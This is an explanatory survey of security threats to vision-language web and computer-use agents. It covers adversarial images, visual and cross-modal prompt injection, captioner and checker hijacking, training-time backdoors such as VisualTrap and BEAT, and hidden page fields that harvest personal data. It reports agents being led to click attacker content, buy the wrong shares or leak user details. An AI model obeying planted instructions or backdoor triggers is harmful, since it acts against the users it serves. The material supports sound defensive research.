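# Security risks of AI agents built on vision-language models

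## What is a vision-language agent, and how does it turn a screenshot into an action?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language agent is software that runs a VLM in a loop. The model receives an image of a screen or a street and writes an action, then other software carries out the action and captures the next image. People use these agents to shop, book travel, fill in forms and operate office programs that have no other interface for automation.

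Most of the pictures an agent sees come from people the user has never met. A seller uploads the product photo, an advertiser supplies the banner, and anyone can put up a poster where a robot will pass. Whoever supplies a picture therefore has some influence over what the agent does next. Security researchers have found several ways to exploit this, some of which require no access to the model or the website.

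*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language-model-based system that perceives its environment, keeps track of state over many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes its environment through tools. A plain language model takes one input and gives one output. A person might notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent that has been fooled can click before anyone has a chance to check.

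### How an image becomes a list of vectors

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. To handle pictures as well, a model must also turn them into embeddings.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that a very plain method works. Their Vision Transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as if it were a word. An image $H$ pixels high and $W$ wide, cut into patches $P$ pixels on a side, gives

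$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. A 224-by-224 photo with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values apiece, so 768 numbers, and the network multiplies these by a matrix it has learned in training to get the patch's embedding. It then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, since otherwise a shuffled image would look the same to it as the original. After that come layers of self-attention, in which every patch's vector takes in information from all the others. By the end, the vector for one corner of the photo depends on the whole photo.

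Patches also reduce computation, because attention compares every piece of the image with every other, and 196 patches require far fewer comparisons than 50,176 pixels. But a screenshot of a 1024-by-768-pixel browser window, the size in one of OpenAI's code samples, would give 3,072 patches of this size. Ordinary web text is about 16 pixels tall, or roughly one patch high. Small print can become illegible if the software shrinks the screenshot before dividing it into patches. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* includes a zoom action for this reason.

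### A shared space for pictures and words

The patch vectors described so far are not linked to language. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made that link with a system called CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training). They collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text, and trained two encoders together. One turns an image into a single vector and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length.

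In each round of training they took 32,768 image-text pairs and compared every image with every text. That makes 32,768 true pairings and over a billion false ones. Training adjusted both encoders to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower the similarity of the false ones. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

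The formula divides out the vectors' lengths, so only their direction affects the score. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3), which are at right angles, score 0. Opposite vectors score −1. CLIP's vectors contain many more than two numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

*Generative Models* (2026) describes the training task as a set of multiple-choice questions: given this image, which of the $N$ texts belongs to it, and given this text, which image? To get a probability for each answer, CLIP multiplies the cosines by a learned scale $s$ and normalises:

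$$P(\text{text } j \mid \text{image } i) = \frac{e^{\,s\cos(u_i, v_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\,s\cos(u_i, v_k)}}$$

Radford and colleagues capped $s$ at 100. At that value, a text whose cosine similarity to the image is just 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable. A small change in the direction of an image's vector can therefore change which text is most probable, and some people later try to cause such changes on purpose.

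The trained encoders can sort images into categories they were not trained on. The text encoder embeds the category names, and the system picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known older classifier, on the ImageNet test without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. It also learned to read printed words in images to some degree, without separate training for that task.

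A high cosine means that a text resembles the text found with similar pictures online, not that the text is true. A photo that looks like it shows expensive goods will have a high cosine with words about expensive goods, regardless of what the seller ships.

### How the picture reaches the language model

CLIP can compare a picture with a sentence but can't write one. LLaVA, an open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, shows how little it takes to add the missing part. An image $X_v$ goes through a CLIP encoder $g$, which gives a set of visual features $Z_v = g(X_v)$. A learned matrix $W$ then converts them:

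$$H_v = W Z_v$$

The vectors in $H_v$ have the same dimension as the language model's word embeddings, so the model can process them in one sequence with the user's text, as if someone had typed a few hundred unusual words before the question.

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a version in which a small neural network replaces the single matrix. In the first phase of training, the image encoder and the language model stay fixed while the small network learns from captioned images, until the language model can reproduce a caption from the converted picture. The finished system writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on everything earlier in the sequence, including the picture. When the reply is a command, the choice between two products can therefore depend on which number the model writes next.

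Other designs connect the vision encoder and the language model in more complex ways, and the companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about how they do this. LLaVA is best treated as a documented example of a common pattern.

### One step of a purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp for under $40. The agent does this in a series of short steps, in which it types a search, looks through the results, opens a product page and puts the lamp in the basket. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents the WebMirage attack, divides each step into four stages.

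The agent's software first builds an observation by taking a screenshot of the results page and listing the things a user can click or type into, such as each lamp's link, the search box and the sorting menu. It gives each item an identifying number, perhaps 21 for the third lamp. Some agents draw these numbers onto the screenshot in small boxes, and others pull the list from the page's code and pass it along as text.

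In the next step, model inference, the VLM receives the user's request together with the observation and answers in free text. For example, it might recommend clicking 21 and add that this lamp is within budget. To do this, the model has to match the words of the task to a particular place or object in the image, which researchers call grounding.

Then ordinary software, often a simple pattern-matching rule, extracts the command from the model's answer. It keeps "Click [21]" and discards the explanation, so if the number is wrong, the agent clicks the wrong element even when the explanation sounds sensible.

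In the last stage, execution, the agent looks up which element 21 stands for and clicks it. The lamp's page opens, and the cycle begins again with a new screenshot. The numbers apply only until the page reloads or changes. If the shop reloads its results with an extra advert at the top, the same lamp may become 22. An attacker who wants the agent to pick a certain lamp therefore has to get the model to write that lamp's current number.

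Commercial tools follow much the same loop, with some of the stages merged. In Google's *Computer use*, the model returns a structured action with coordinates on a 1000 by 1000 grid. The developer's application converts the coordinates to pixels and carries out the action. For example, the point (450, 120) becomes pixel (648, 108) on a 1440 by 900 screen. With Anthropic's tool, the developer's application also runs each action, in an environment the developer controls, and sends back the result.

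Some agents can now take several actions between screenshots instead of one. Claude, Anthropic's model, can return a short batch in a single reply, such as a click, some typing and a new screenshot. Because one reply may complete something that used to take several, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to check before each action in the batch. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends going further and letting the model write small programs, with loops and conditions, that operate the interface.

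### Agents that see only pixels, and agents that also get a list

A computer-use agent receives only screenshots, so it finds the "Add to basket" button by its appearance and gives the button's position on the screen. A browser-use agent also receives an indexed list of the page's interactive elements, so it can identify the button by its index. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests the two kinds separately because a defence that needs the page's text can't work for an agent that receives only screenshots.

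A computer-use agent can use any program a person can see, including old desktop software. A browser-use agent works only inside web pages but is less likely to miss its target. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a reference to a button still works after the layout shifts, when a pixel position might not. These references come from the accessibility tree, the outline of a page that browsers also provide to screen readers for blind users. For content the outline doesn't cover, such as embedded video or graphics that the page draws itself, Anthropic has Claude use screenshots and coordinates instead.

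The screenshot still matters when the model has the list. Twelve lamps may produce twelve nearly identical entries, and Han and colleagues point out that the model then relies on the screenshot to tell them apart. The list can also leave out important information. In the browser-use setup that Zhang and colleagues describe, each entry gives an index, a role (such as "button") and a label, so neither kind of agent learns from its observation where a button leads.

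### What these agents may do in late 2026

Ordinary subscribers can now have an agent do much of an errand, but companies differ on whether it may make purchases and when the user must step in. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent can compare products, fill a shopping cart and book restaurants or travel. It can reach every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also sign in through Google's password manager, which does not show it the passwords. Google may ask the user to take over for the payment, and it holds the user responsible for the agent's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. Under Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude may not make purchases in any mode. For other actions, the default in the newer version of its side panel is for Claude to review each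 action for safety and alert the user only when something needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it buys anything or shares personal information.

Those rules apply to finished consumer products. Businesses that build their own agents on the same models set most of the rules themselves, and the stakes can be higher. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* works through the example of an agent that files insurance claims on an insurer's website. OpenAI tells such developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and to keep users in control of purchases and other changes that are hard to reverse, but the developer's own application has to enforce this.

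### The basic terms for attacks

The oldest attack on image models is the adversarial example: a picture with small, calculated changes that make a model get it wrong. Formally, take a model $f$ and an image $x$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $f(x+\delta)$ is a wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer, while no single value in $\delta$ exceeds a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

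A common limit is 8/255. Digital images usually store each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, which makes one step 1/255. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets each number move up or down by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. People will rarely notice the change in a busy photo, but they might see a faint grain in a patch of clear sky.

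Such small changes can have a large effect mainly because the limit applies to each number separately, and all of them may change at once. A 224-by-224 photo contains 150,528 numbers. If a model's score were just a weighted sum of them, with weights $w_i$, moving every number by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score would increase it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Each number's contribution is small, but they all add to the score, whereas the effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over such short distances they often behave enough like one for the argument to hold.

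In the classical setting, the attacker controls the whole image and succeeds if the model's answer changes. Han and colleagues note that a web page is harder to attack. The attacker may control only one thumbnail among many, and the effect has to persist until the agent clicks.

In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the agent will process, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. Google lists websites, emails, documents and multimedia among the possible carriers, and warns that the instructions may be hidden from the user but readable by the agent. When the instructions appear in an image or on the screen, for instance in a pop-up, researchers call the attack visual prompt injection. Unlike an adversarial example, which makes the model misperceive an image, a prompt injection can work even when the model reads the image correctly.

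Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate exactly how changing each pixel would affect the output. Anyone can get this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights online. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders usually have only this kind of access to commercial models. An attacker's access can change during an attack. In the study by Han and colleagues, the attackers have full white-box access while they prepare an image, but once the agent is running they control only that image.

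Researchers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the number of successful trials divided by the total number of trials. They also decide what counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues separate three levels: the agent lands on the attacker's page, interacts with that page, or finishes what the attacker wanted, such as submitting sensitive information. Suppose that in 100 trials an agent reaches the page 80 times and submits the information 30 times. Two teams could report success rates of 80% and 30% from the same trials.

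## Why does combining vision and language create new weaknesses?

A VLM processes an image and the user's question together, so the image can affect how the model handles the question. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for a failure to keep instructions separate from the content an agent is working on. Text-only agents have this problem too, but images make it worse because they can influence the model without containing any readable words.

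### Moving a picture towards a phrase

An attacker can use CLIP's similarity score as a guide to change a picture's pixels slightly and bring its vector closer to that of a chosen phrase. Because images and text share a vector space, the attacker can aim for almost anything they can put into words, such as a different colour of phone, whereas an older image classifier would limit them to its fixed list of categories.

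In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) used CLIP to attack commercial models whose weights they could not see. They altered photos so that four CLIP encoders placed them nearer to a false description and further from the true one. When they asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, to caption the photos, 71% of its captions matched the false description. When they used only one of the four encoders, the figure was between 9% and 31%. They think using four worked better because a change that works on several encoders probably exploits something the encoders have in common, which other companies' models may share.

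The effect shrank once the photo was part of a web page. An agent built on GPT-4o that captioned each image separately before acting wrote false captions 38% of the time and did what the attacker wanted 19% of the time. An agent that saw only the full screenshot did what the attacker wanted 10% of the time. In a simplified version of the task, a small photo next to accurate text about the original fooled the model in 13% of trials, and a large photo with no such text fooled it in 55%. So accurate text on the page gives some protection, and a phone app that fills the screen with one picture may be riskier than a crowded results page.

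### One scene made out of two

When a photo is altered to mislead a model, the model's description sometimes still includes parts of the original. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used 469 pairs of photos and Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model. They changed the first photo in each pair so that every vector the language model received from it moved towards the vector at the same position in the second photo. In one pair, the first photo showed a dog and stone steps, and the second showed a cat. When asked about the altered dog photo, the model described a tabby cat lying on sunlit stone steps.

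In semantic fusion, a model receives conflicting visual signals and describes them as a single scene. In one example, an old film clip was altered to resemble a video of someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, along with the film's outdoor setting and watermark. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which was in neither video.

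When the evidence in an image conflicts, a vision-language model tends to describe one consistent scene anyway, probably because the human-written captions it learned from nearly always do. Its training data contains few examples of captions reporting that half the evidence points to a dog and half to a cat. For an agent's user, a coherent but wrong description is worse than gibberish, because the user can't tell from a log entry about a cat on some steps that anything went wrong.

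Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar asked the model separate questions about each altered photo. They counted a complete replacement only if its answers identified the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. When colour values changed by at most 4/255 (about 1.6% of the colour range), 38.2% of photos met this standard. In another 42.4%, the model confirmed the new object but failed at least one of the other questions. Videos needed smaller changes, with 35.9% meeting the full standard when no colour value moved by more than 1/255.

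In the experiments, adding the new object and removing the old one were separate problems. One method only pushed the model towards a chosen answer. Its rate of complete replacement levelled off at about 24%, even with much larger changes, because the model often still reported the original object. Another method made the original fade but put nothing in its place. Fusion would be expected if an attack can add the new object without fully removing the old one.

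These percentages come from short questions and don't measure how often semantic fusion occurs. The researchers asked for detailed descriptions only in selected examples, so nobody knows how common fusion is. The attack required the model's weights and fed images to the model without compression or resizing. The researchers tested it on two Qwen models and no agents, and they used one language model to grade the answers without checking its grades against people's. The study is good evidence that a VLM can turn contradictory signals into a plausible story, but it doesn't show that an online seller could make this happen.

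### When the picture changes the question

The attacks described so far change what the model reports seeing. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CrossMPI, which aims to change how the model understands the user's words without altering them. The attack depends on how the language model's layers mix information from the picture and the text.

To find where visual and language information combine, researchers gave the model MiniGPT4 pictures of animals and asked which animal each one showed. At every layer, they trained a small classifier to identify the animal from the model's internal state. In the middle layers, rewording the question made little difference, but asking about a plant instead of an animal reduced the classifiers' accuracy by about 25%, which shows that the question was affecting how the model represented the picture by that depth.

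CrossMPI exploits the same mixing of vision and language by altering the picture. When the model processes the altered picture with the user's real question, its middle layers end up in roughly the state that the attacker's own question and picture would have produced. For example, a user who asks about the colour of a bus might get an answer about a sheep.

Across six models and three image collections, the attack worked 66.36% of the time on average. Its success rate exceeded 90% on several models from 2023 but was only 13% to 29% on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six. The average somewhat overstates what a real attacker could achieve, because for each model under attack it uses whichever model had proved best for preparing the images, and a real attacker would not know that in advance. The attacker must also know the user's exact question and the original image. SmoothVLM, a simple defence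 that combines the model's answers to many randomly masked copies of the image, cut the success rate to below 10%, though the researchers had not tailored their images to get past it.

It is less clear that the model misunderstood the question. The attacker's task was always to name the animal or object in the picture, so the desired answer was "sheep", "cat" or "phone". A picture that made "sheep" a very likely answer to any question might pass the same test. The best evidence against this explanation is that a rival method, which only moved the picture's embedding towards that of the target picture, averaged 40.73%. But the evidence that the middle layers play a special role is thin. In one comparison, attacks aimed at the early, middle and final layers succeeded 89%, 90% and 87% of the time.

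### Changing the picture and the words together

An attacker who controls both an image and some text can make them support each other. For example, the photo and description in a listing could suggest the same false claim. *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents CrossInject, an attack that alters the image to resemble a picture of the attacker's task, adds text to the user's command, and plants the task itself in a document or web page that the agent reads.

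Researchers tested the attack on an agent that writes recipes and another that writes poems, each built on two open-weight models. The attacker wanted the agents to do unrelated jobs, such as judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the attacker simply stated the request in a document, one version of the recipe agent obeyed 25.3% of the time, compared with 97.0% under the full attack. When the attacker used a web page to try to make one of the poetry agents edit text, success rose only from 5.3% to 8.3%.

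An older method that altered only the image never worked on these agents, but altering the image did help when the attack also added text. In the sentence-judging test, removing the image change lowered the attack's success rate by 6 to 28 percentage points, depending on the agent, and replacing it with random noise lowered the rate by about as much. Removing the added command text lowered it by 6 to 47 points. Averaging the figures in the paper's tables gives losses of about 18 points for the image change and 19 for the command text, although the paper's body text reports 18.7 and 24.8. An image that is harmless on its own can therefore make a text attack considerably stronger, so testing the two separately may miss the danger.

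The main limitation is that an attacker may not control every input. A seller can edit a photo and a product description but not what a shopper types to their own agent. A small test with a model vehicle and an altered stop sign has the same limitation. Success rose from 4 runs in 10 to 9 in 10, but the researchers gave the vehicle the harmful command directly.

Misleading text alone can also override what an image shows. When Wu and colleagues added misleading text to listings, a GPT-4o agent did what the attacker wanted in 40% of tasks, even though every task required looking at the screenshot.

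### Following an attack through an agent

Many agents contain more than one model. One may describe images, another choose actions and a third check the work. Chu points out that a defence at one component can't detect an attack that passes through another. Wu and colleagues developed a way to measure the routes such attacks take.

They draw an agent as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever one component's output becomes another's input. Take an arrow $e$, and let $c$ be whatever passes along it in one run, such as a caption. They set $\text{AdvIn}(c)$ to 1 if a component that followed $c$ perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and to 0 otherwise. The arrow's weight is the average over many runs:

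$$\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{AdvIn}(c)\right]$$

If 80% of captions point the agent towards the attacker's goal, the arrow leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8. If the model that chooses actions follows half of those captions, its outgoing arrow has a weight of 0.4. A component that lowers the weight blocks part of the attack.

For their experiments, the researchers built VWA-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. Each task started from a user request that the best available agent could complete when it was not under attack. The researchers chose a photo or a piece of text that the agent would encounter and gave the attacker a goal that conflicted with the user's. The goal was either to make the agent get a detail of an item wrong, such as its colour or price, or to make it take an action, such as adding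 the item to the basket or leaving a comment. A script then checked the agent's answer or the final state of the site.

In the image attacks, the attacker could make barely visible changes to one photo, which took up less than 5% of the screenshot. Each run began on the page with the photo, so the success rates apply to agents that have already reached the attacker's listing. A real attacker would first have to get the agent there.

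The weakest part was the captioner, a small open-weight model that agents of that period often used to describe each image because the captions helped the main model. The attackers had the captioner's weights, so they could alter a photo until the captioner produced text of their choosing, including instructions. Someone who could only upload a photo therefore had much the same power as someone who could write on the page. The attacker's text appeared in 92% of captions. GPT-4V then carried out the attacker's goal in 67% of tasks. The newer GPT-4o did so in 31%, so about two thirds of the attacks that reached it failed.

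### When a second check helps

An obvious remedy is to add a component that checks the agent's work. Wu and colleagues tested two versions of this, both with GPT-4o. In a reflexion agent, an evaluator reviews the whole attempt and can send it back once with written feedback. In a tree-search agent, the main model suggests up to three actions at each step, and a separate value function scores them so the agent can take the best one.

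| Agent | Attack on the main model only | Attack on both | Attack on the checker only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 31% | – | – |
| Reflexion | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Tree search | 26% | 38% | 8% |

An evaluator whose input the attack had not reached caught some hijacked attempts. It still accepted hijacked first attempts in 18% of all tasks, and second attempts added another 7%. When the attack also reached the evaluator, the evaluator accepted more hijacked attempts and rejected some good ones, with feedback that steered the agent towards the attacker's goal. Tree search has a similar weakness because the agent considers unlikely actions, which gives a compromised value function more chances to pick a harmful one.

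The researchers kept the checker out of the attack by giving it a truthful caption of the photo while the main model received the false one. A real checker would usually look at the same web page, and therefore the same altered photo, so the "both" column is more realistic for most designs. The differences are small, though, since 31% and 36% of 200 tasks are only about ten tasks apart. The experiment shows convincingly that a checker can become a target, but it gives only a rough idea of how much harm that does.

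In the researchers' most effective defence, GPT-4o captioned every image itself and overrode any text on the page that contradicted its captions. This cut the success rate of the captioner attack to nearly zero. But GPT-4o's captions were false 38% of the time in the CLIP-based attack, so an attacker who switched to that attack might succeed in up to 38% of tasks.

All of these agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The idea that a checker needs its own trustworthy source of information remains more relevant.

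### Does more reasoning protect the agent?

Newer models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that longer reasoning helps models resist attacks. The study tested OpenAI's o1 models with different amounts of reasoning and no special training against the attacks. In one test, the models had to answer a question from a web page that contained both the right answer and planted instructions to output something else. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. Human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to get o1-preview to break its rules at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

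Extra reasoning worked best as a defense when the rule was clear. It did little when it was debatable whether a request broke the rules, and attackers kept finding wordings that got through. Zaremba and colleagues also found that an attacker could sometimes persuade a model to think less, which made other attacks more effective.

Longer reasoning helped less with pictures. The researchers tested a version of o1 that could process images on pictures that others had altered to fool Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. It classified them more accurately when it reasoned for longer, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39%. They suspect that reasoning can't do much once the vision encoder has passed on a distorted version of the picture.

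To test this, they compared ordinary models with models that had gone through adversarial training, which uses altered images to teach a model to handle them. Each model classified the same 200 images, in clean and altered versions, with and without a chain of thought. The first three models in the table chose from 30 possible answers and the last two from 1,000, so the useful comparison is within each row.

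| Model | Adversarial training | Clean images, without → with reasoning | Altered images, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

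In the two models with adversarial training, reasoning helped about as much on altered images as on clean ones. In the other three, it helped roughly half as much on altered images, or less. McDonald and colleagues report no significant benefit for those three, but their threshold was strict and two of the models gained 5 to 6.5 points, so it would be fairer to say that reasoning helped them less.

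A test with an altered photo of a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout, shows why the vision encoder matters. After light adversarial training of its encoder, a model that reasons at length mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. Without that training, it mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent and gave the wrong answer.

Other studies found that reasoning can make models more vulnerable. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found that adding visual steps to a model's reasoning, such as picking out the relevant part of an image, made its answers more accurate but also more sensitive to small changes in the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) cites earlier findings that a long chain of thought can draw a model's attention away from the image and towards its own text. *Automating Agent Hijacking via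 Structural Template Injection* (2026), which used planted text rather than images, found that Qwen-Flash was easier to hijack in nearly all scenarios with thinking switched on. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the planted task but no better at noticing that the task was malicious.

Tests of commercial agents give mixed evidence on whether extended thinking makes them more vulnerable. In Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8, reported in VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, planted instructions succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them when thinking was on. Turning thinking off brought the rate to zero. Extended thinking made little difference in computer-use tests of two other Claude models, summarised in *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The success rate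 was 12.0% with it and 14.4% without it for Sonnet 4.6, and 0.43% and 0.39% respectively for Mythos Preview. The later Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These tests all used planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about attacks that alter pixels.

Reasoning seems to help most when the model has a clear rule to apply and its encoder has preserved what the picture shows. If either is missing, a longer chain of thought may just add more reasoning based on bad evidence.

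### Why resistance to small pixel changes is not enough

Researchers usually call a model robust on an image if no change within the limit $\varepsilon$ alters its answer. This robustness is useful, but it covers only pictures that are almost identical to the original. If a seller photographs the same desk lamp again on a marble table in warm light, thousands of pixels will change by far more than eight steps out of 255, so the definition doesn't apply to the new photo. A good model should notice the difference, since the lamp does look more expensive. If the agent then concludes that the lamp is better, the mistake is in its reasoning, not its vision. Prompt injection doesn't depend on a visual error either.

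McDonald and colleagues saw something close to this limit when they used much larger pixel changes than usual to make models call a football in a photo a cube. An ordinary model gave the wrong answer after the attack added what looked like noise, and the ball still looked round. The attack fooled a model with heavy adversarial training only by making the ball look more like a cube. This is real progress because a person could notice the change, but a seller who can upload any photo doesn't need to hide the change from someone who never saw the original.

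Even with tiny changes to an image, a model may pass a test only because the attack was weak. Earlier attempts to replace one object with another had little success at 4/255 or below, so VLMs looked safe in that range until Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tried a more direct method. Most such tests also examine only one model answering one question. An agent may pass the same picture to a captioner, a main model and an evaluator, each with a different prompt, so a test has to send the altered picture to all of them and check what the agent does.

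## What access does an attack need, and from whom is it hidden?

Researchers may call an attack "black-box" or "stealthy" when the word fits only part of it. For example, *AdvAgent* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) describes its attack as black-box because the attacker never sees the model's weights. But the attacker has to edit the web page's code, which few people can do on a major shopping site. The paper also describes the attack as stealthy because the page looks unchanged to a person, although a program that reads the code could find the planted text.

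What an attacker must control is a separate question from who might notice the attack. An attacker may be able to influence a model's training, read its weights, edit a web page, send the model unlimited queries, or supply a single item such as a photo, listed here from most to least privileged. Some attacks need more than one of these.

### Influence over the model

Attackers who can influence training can plant a backdoor, which leaves a model's behaviour normal until a particular trigger appears. In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted one in grounding, the matching of words to places on the screen. They added a small patch of noise to some training screenshots and labelled the patch as the correct place to click. Two models trained this way chose the patch in about 94% of tests, whatever the instruction, compared with 2% to 3% for models trained on clean data. Their accuracy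 on ordinary screenshots barely changed, so a normal quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

The attacker needs to get altered examples into the model's training data, perhaps through a public dataset, but doesn't need the model's weights. The attack worked with as little as 5% of the training examples altered and with patches too faint for people to see. It also survived further training on clean data.

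In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) assume a more powerful attacker, who retrains a model and publishes it as a legitimate improved version. The model behaves normally until it sees the trigger, an everyday object. For example, a simulated household robot cleans a room until it sees a knife, then picks up the knife and puts it on the sofa. Objects look different from every angle, and simpler training made the robot start the attacker's plan in up to 80% of cases where no trigger was present. A second round of training, on pairs of scenes that differed only in the object, made the backdoor more precise. The final attack succeeded up to 80% of the time, and its plans averaged nine steps. *Hidden Ghost Hand* (2025), which studies similar backdoors in phone agents, names malicious service providers and third-party platforms as possible sources.

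An attacker with less access can read the model's weights but does not change them. In WebMirage, Han and colleagues use the weights and the agent's code to compute changes to an image, such as a product thumbnail, that make the agent click on the image.

### Control of the web page

An attacker who can edit a web page's code can show an agent content that people don't see. In *EIA* (environmental injection attack), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) added transparent form fields to saved copies of real websites to try to get an agent to type personal information, such as the user's email address, into them. The attacker they assume doesn't know the user's task and has no access to the model. This attacker could be a dishonest web developer, or someone who has tampered with a software library that an honest developer uses.

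The agent, SeeAct, works in two stages. It first looks at the screenshot and describes its next action in words, then uses the page's code to find the matching element. Because the fake field was transparent, the description was still correct, but the code contained two fields that fitted it. In tests on 177 steps that involved personal information, SeeAct with GPT-4V chose the fake field 70% of the time under the most effective combination of design and position. The same design succeeded in only 4% of steps when the field was at the bottom of the page.

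Even the 70% overstates what an attacker gains, because someone who can add scripts to a page can already copy what visitors type into the real fields, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. But those scripts can't capture the user's full request to the agent, because the user never types it into the page. A request to book a flight might reveal the dates, the destination and an email address. The transparent version of EIA never obtained a full request, since the stage that decides what to type receives only the screenshot. A faintly visible version obtained the full request in up to 16% of steps.

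*EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack, later renamed WebInject, that slightly changes the pixels of a whole page. The attacker needs access to both the page's code and the model's weights. The attacker guesses what users might ask for, then computes a pattern that makes the agent issue one chosen command, such as a click at a particular point. The pattern must still work after the colour adjustment that each type of monitor applies. Earlier pixel attacks ignored that adjustment and never worked in the researchers' tests, whereas WebInject succeeded about 97% of the time on five open-weight models. It did about as well when users worded their requests differently from the attacker's guesses.

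The tests covered 212 real pages and 500 synthetic ones, but measured single actions rather than complete tasks. The researchers did not test commercial models, and acknowledge that attackers may not be able to change the code of a highly trusted site such as Amazon.

### Queries, or a single item

According to the survey *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), attackers who don't have the target model's weights can either query the model and adjust their input based on its answers, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target.

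For AdvAgent, Xu and colleagues queried the target agent and used its responses to train a language model to write more effective misleading text. In one example, an agent that was supposed to buy Microsoft shares bought NVIDIA shares instead. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of 440 tasks against SeeAct with GPT-4V. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) uses feedback to alter images. Its method makes natural-looking changes to a product photo's lighting or background over several rounds and measures which ones make a model choose the product more often. In *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), the attacker controls only an image and also refines the attack using feedback from the model.

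An attacker with content-only access controls one item and can't test it on the agent. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies an advertiser in this position, who can supply text, images and a link, but no scripts, and doesn't know what the user wants. The researchers' ads used only text to mislead agents. On VisualWebArena, agents built on GPT-4o clicked the ad in 73% to 94% of tasks, depending on how they observed the page. UI-TARS, an open-weight agent, clicked the ad in only 22% of browser tasks on another benchmark.

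### Before the attack and while it runs

As with WebMirage, an attacker may need a model's weights only while preparing the attack. An ordinary seller could therefore compute an image on a downloaded open-weight model and then upload it. *MIP against Agent* (2025) placed computed images in a desktop background and a social media post, and *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) did the same in a shop page that shows five products.

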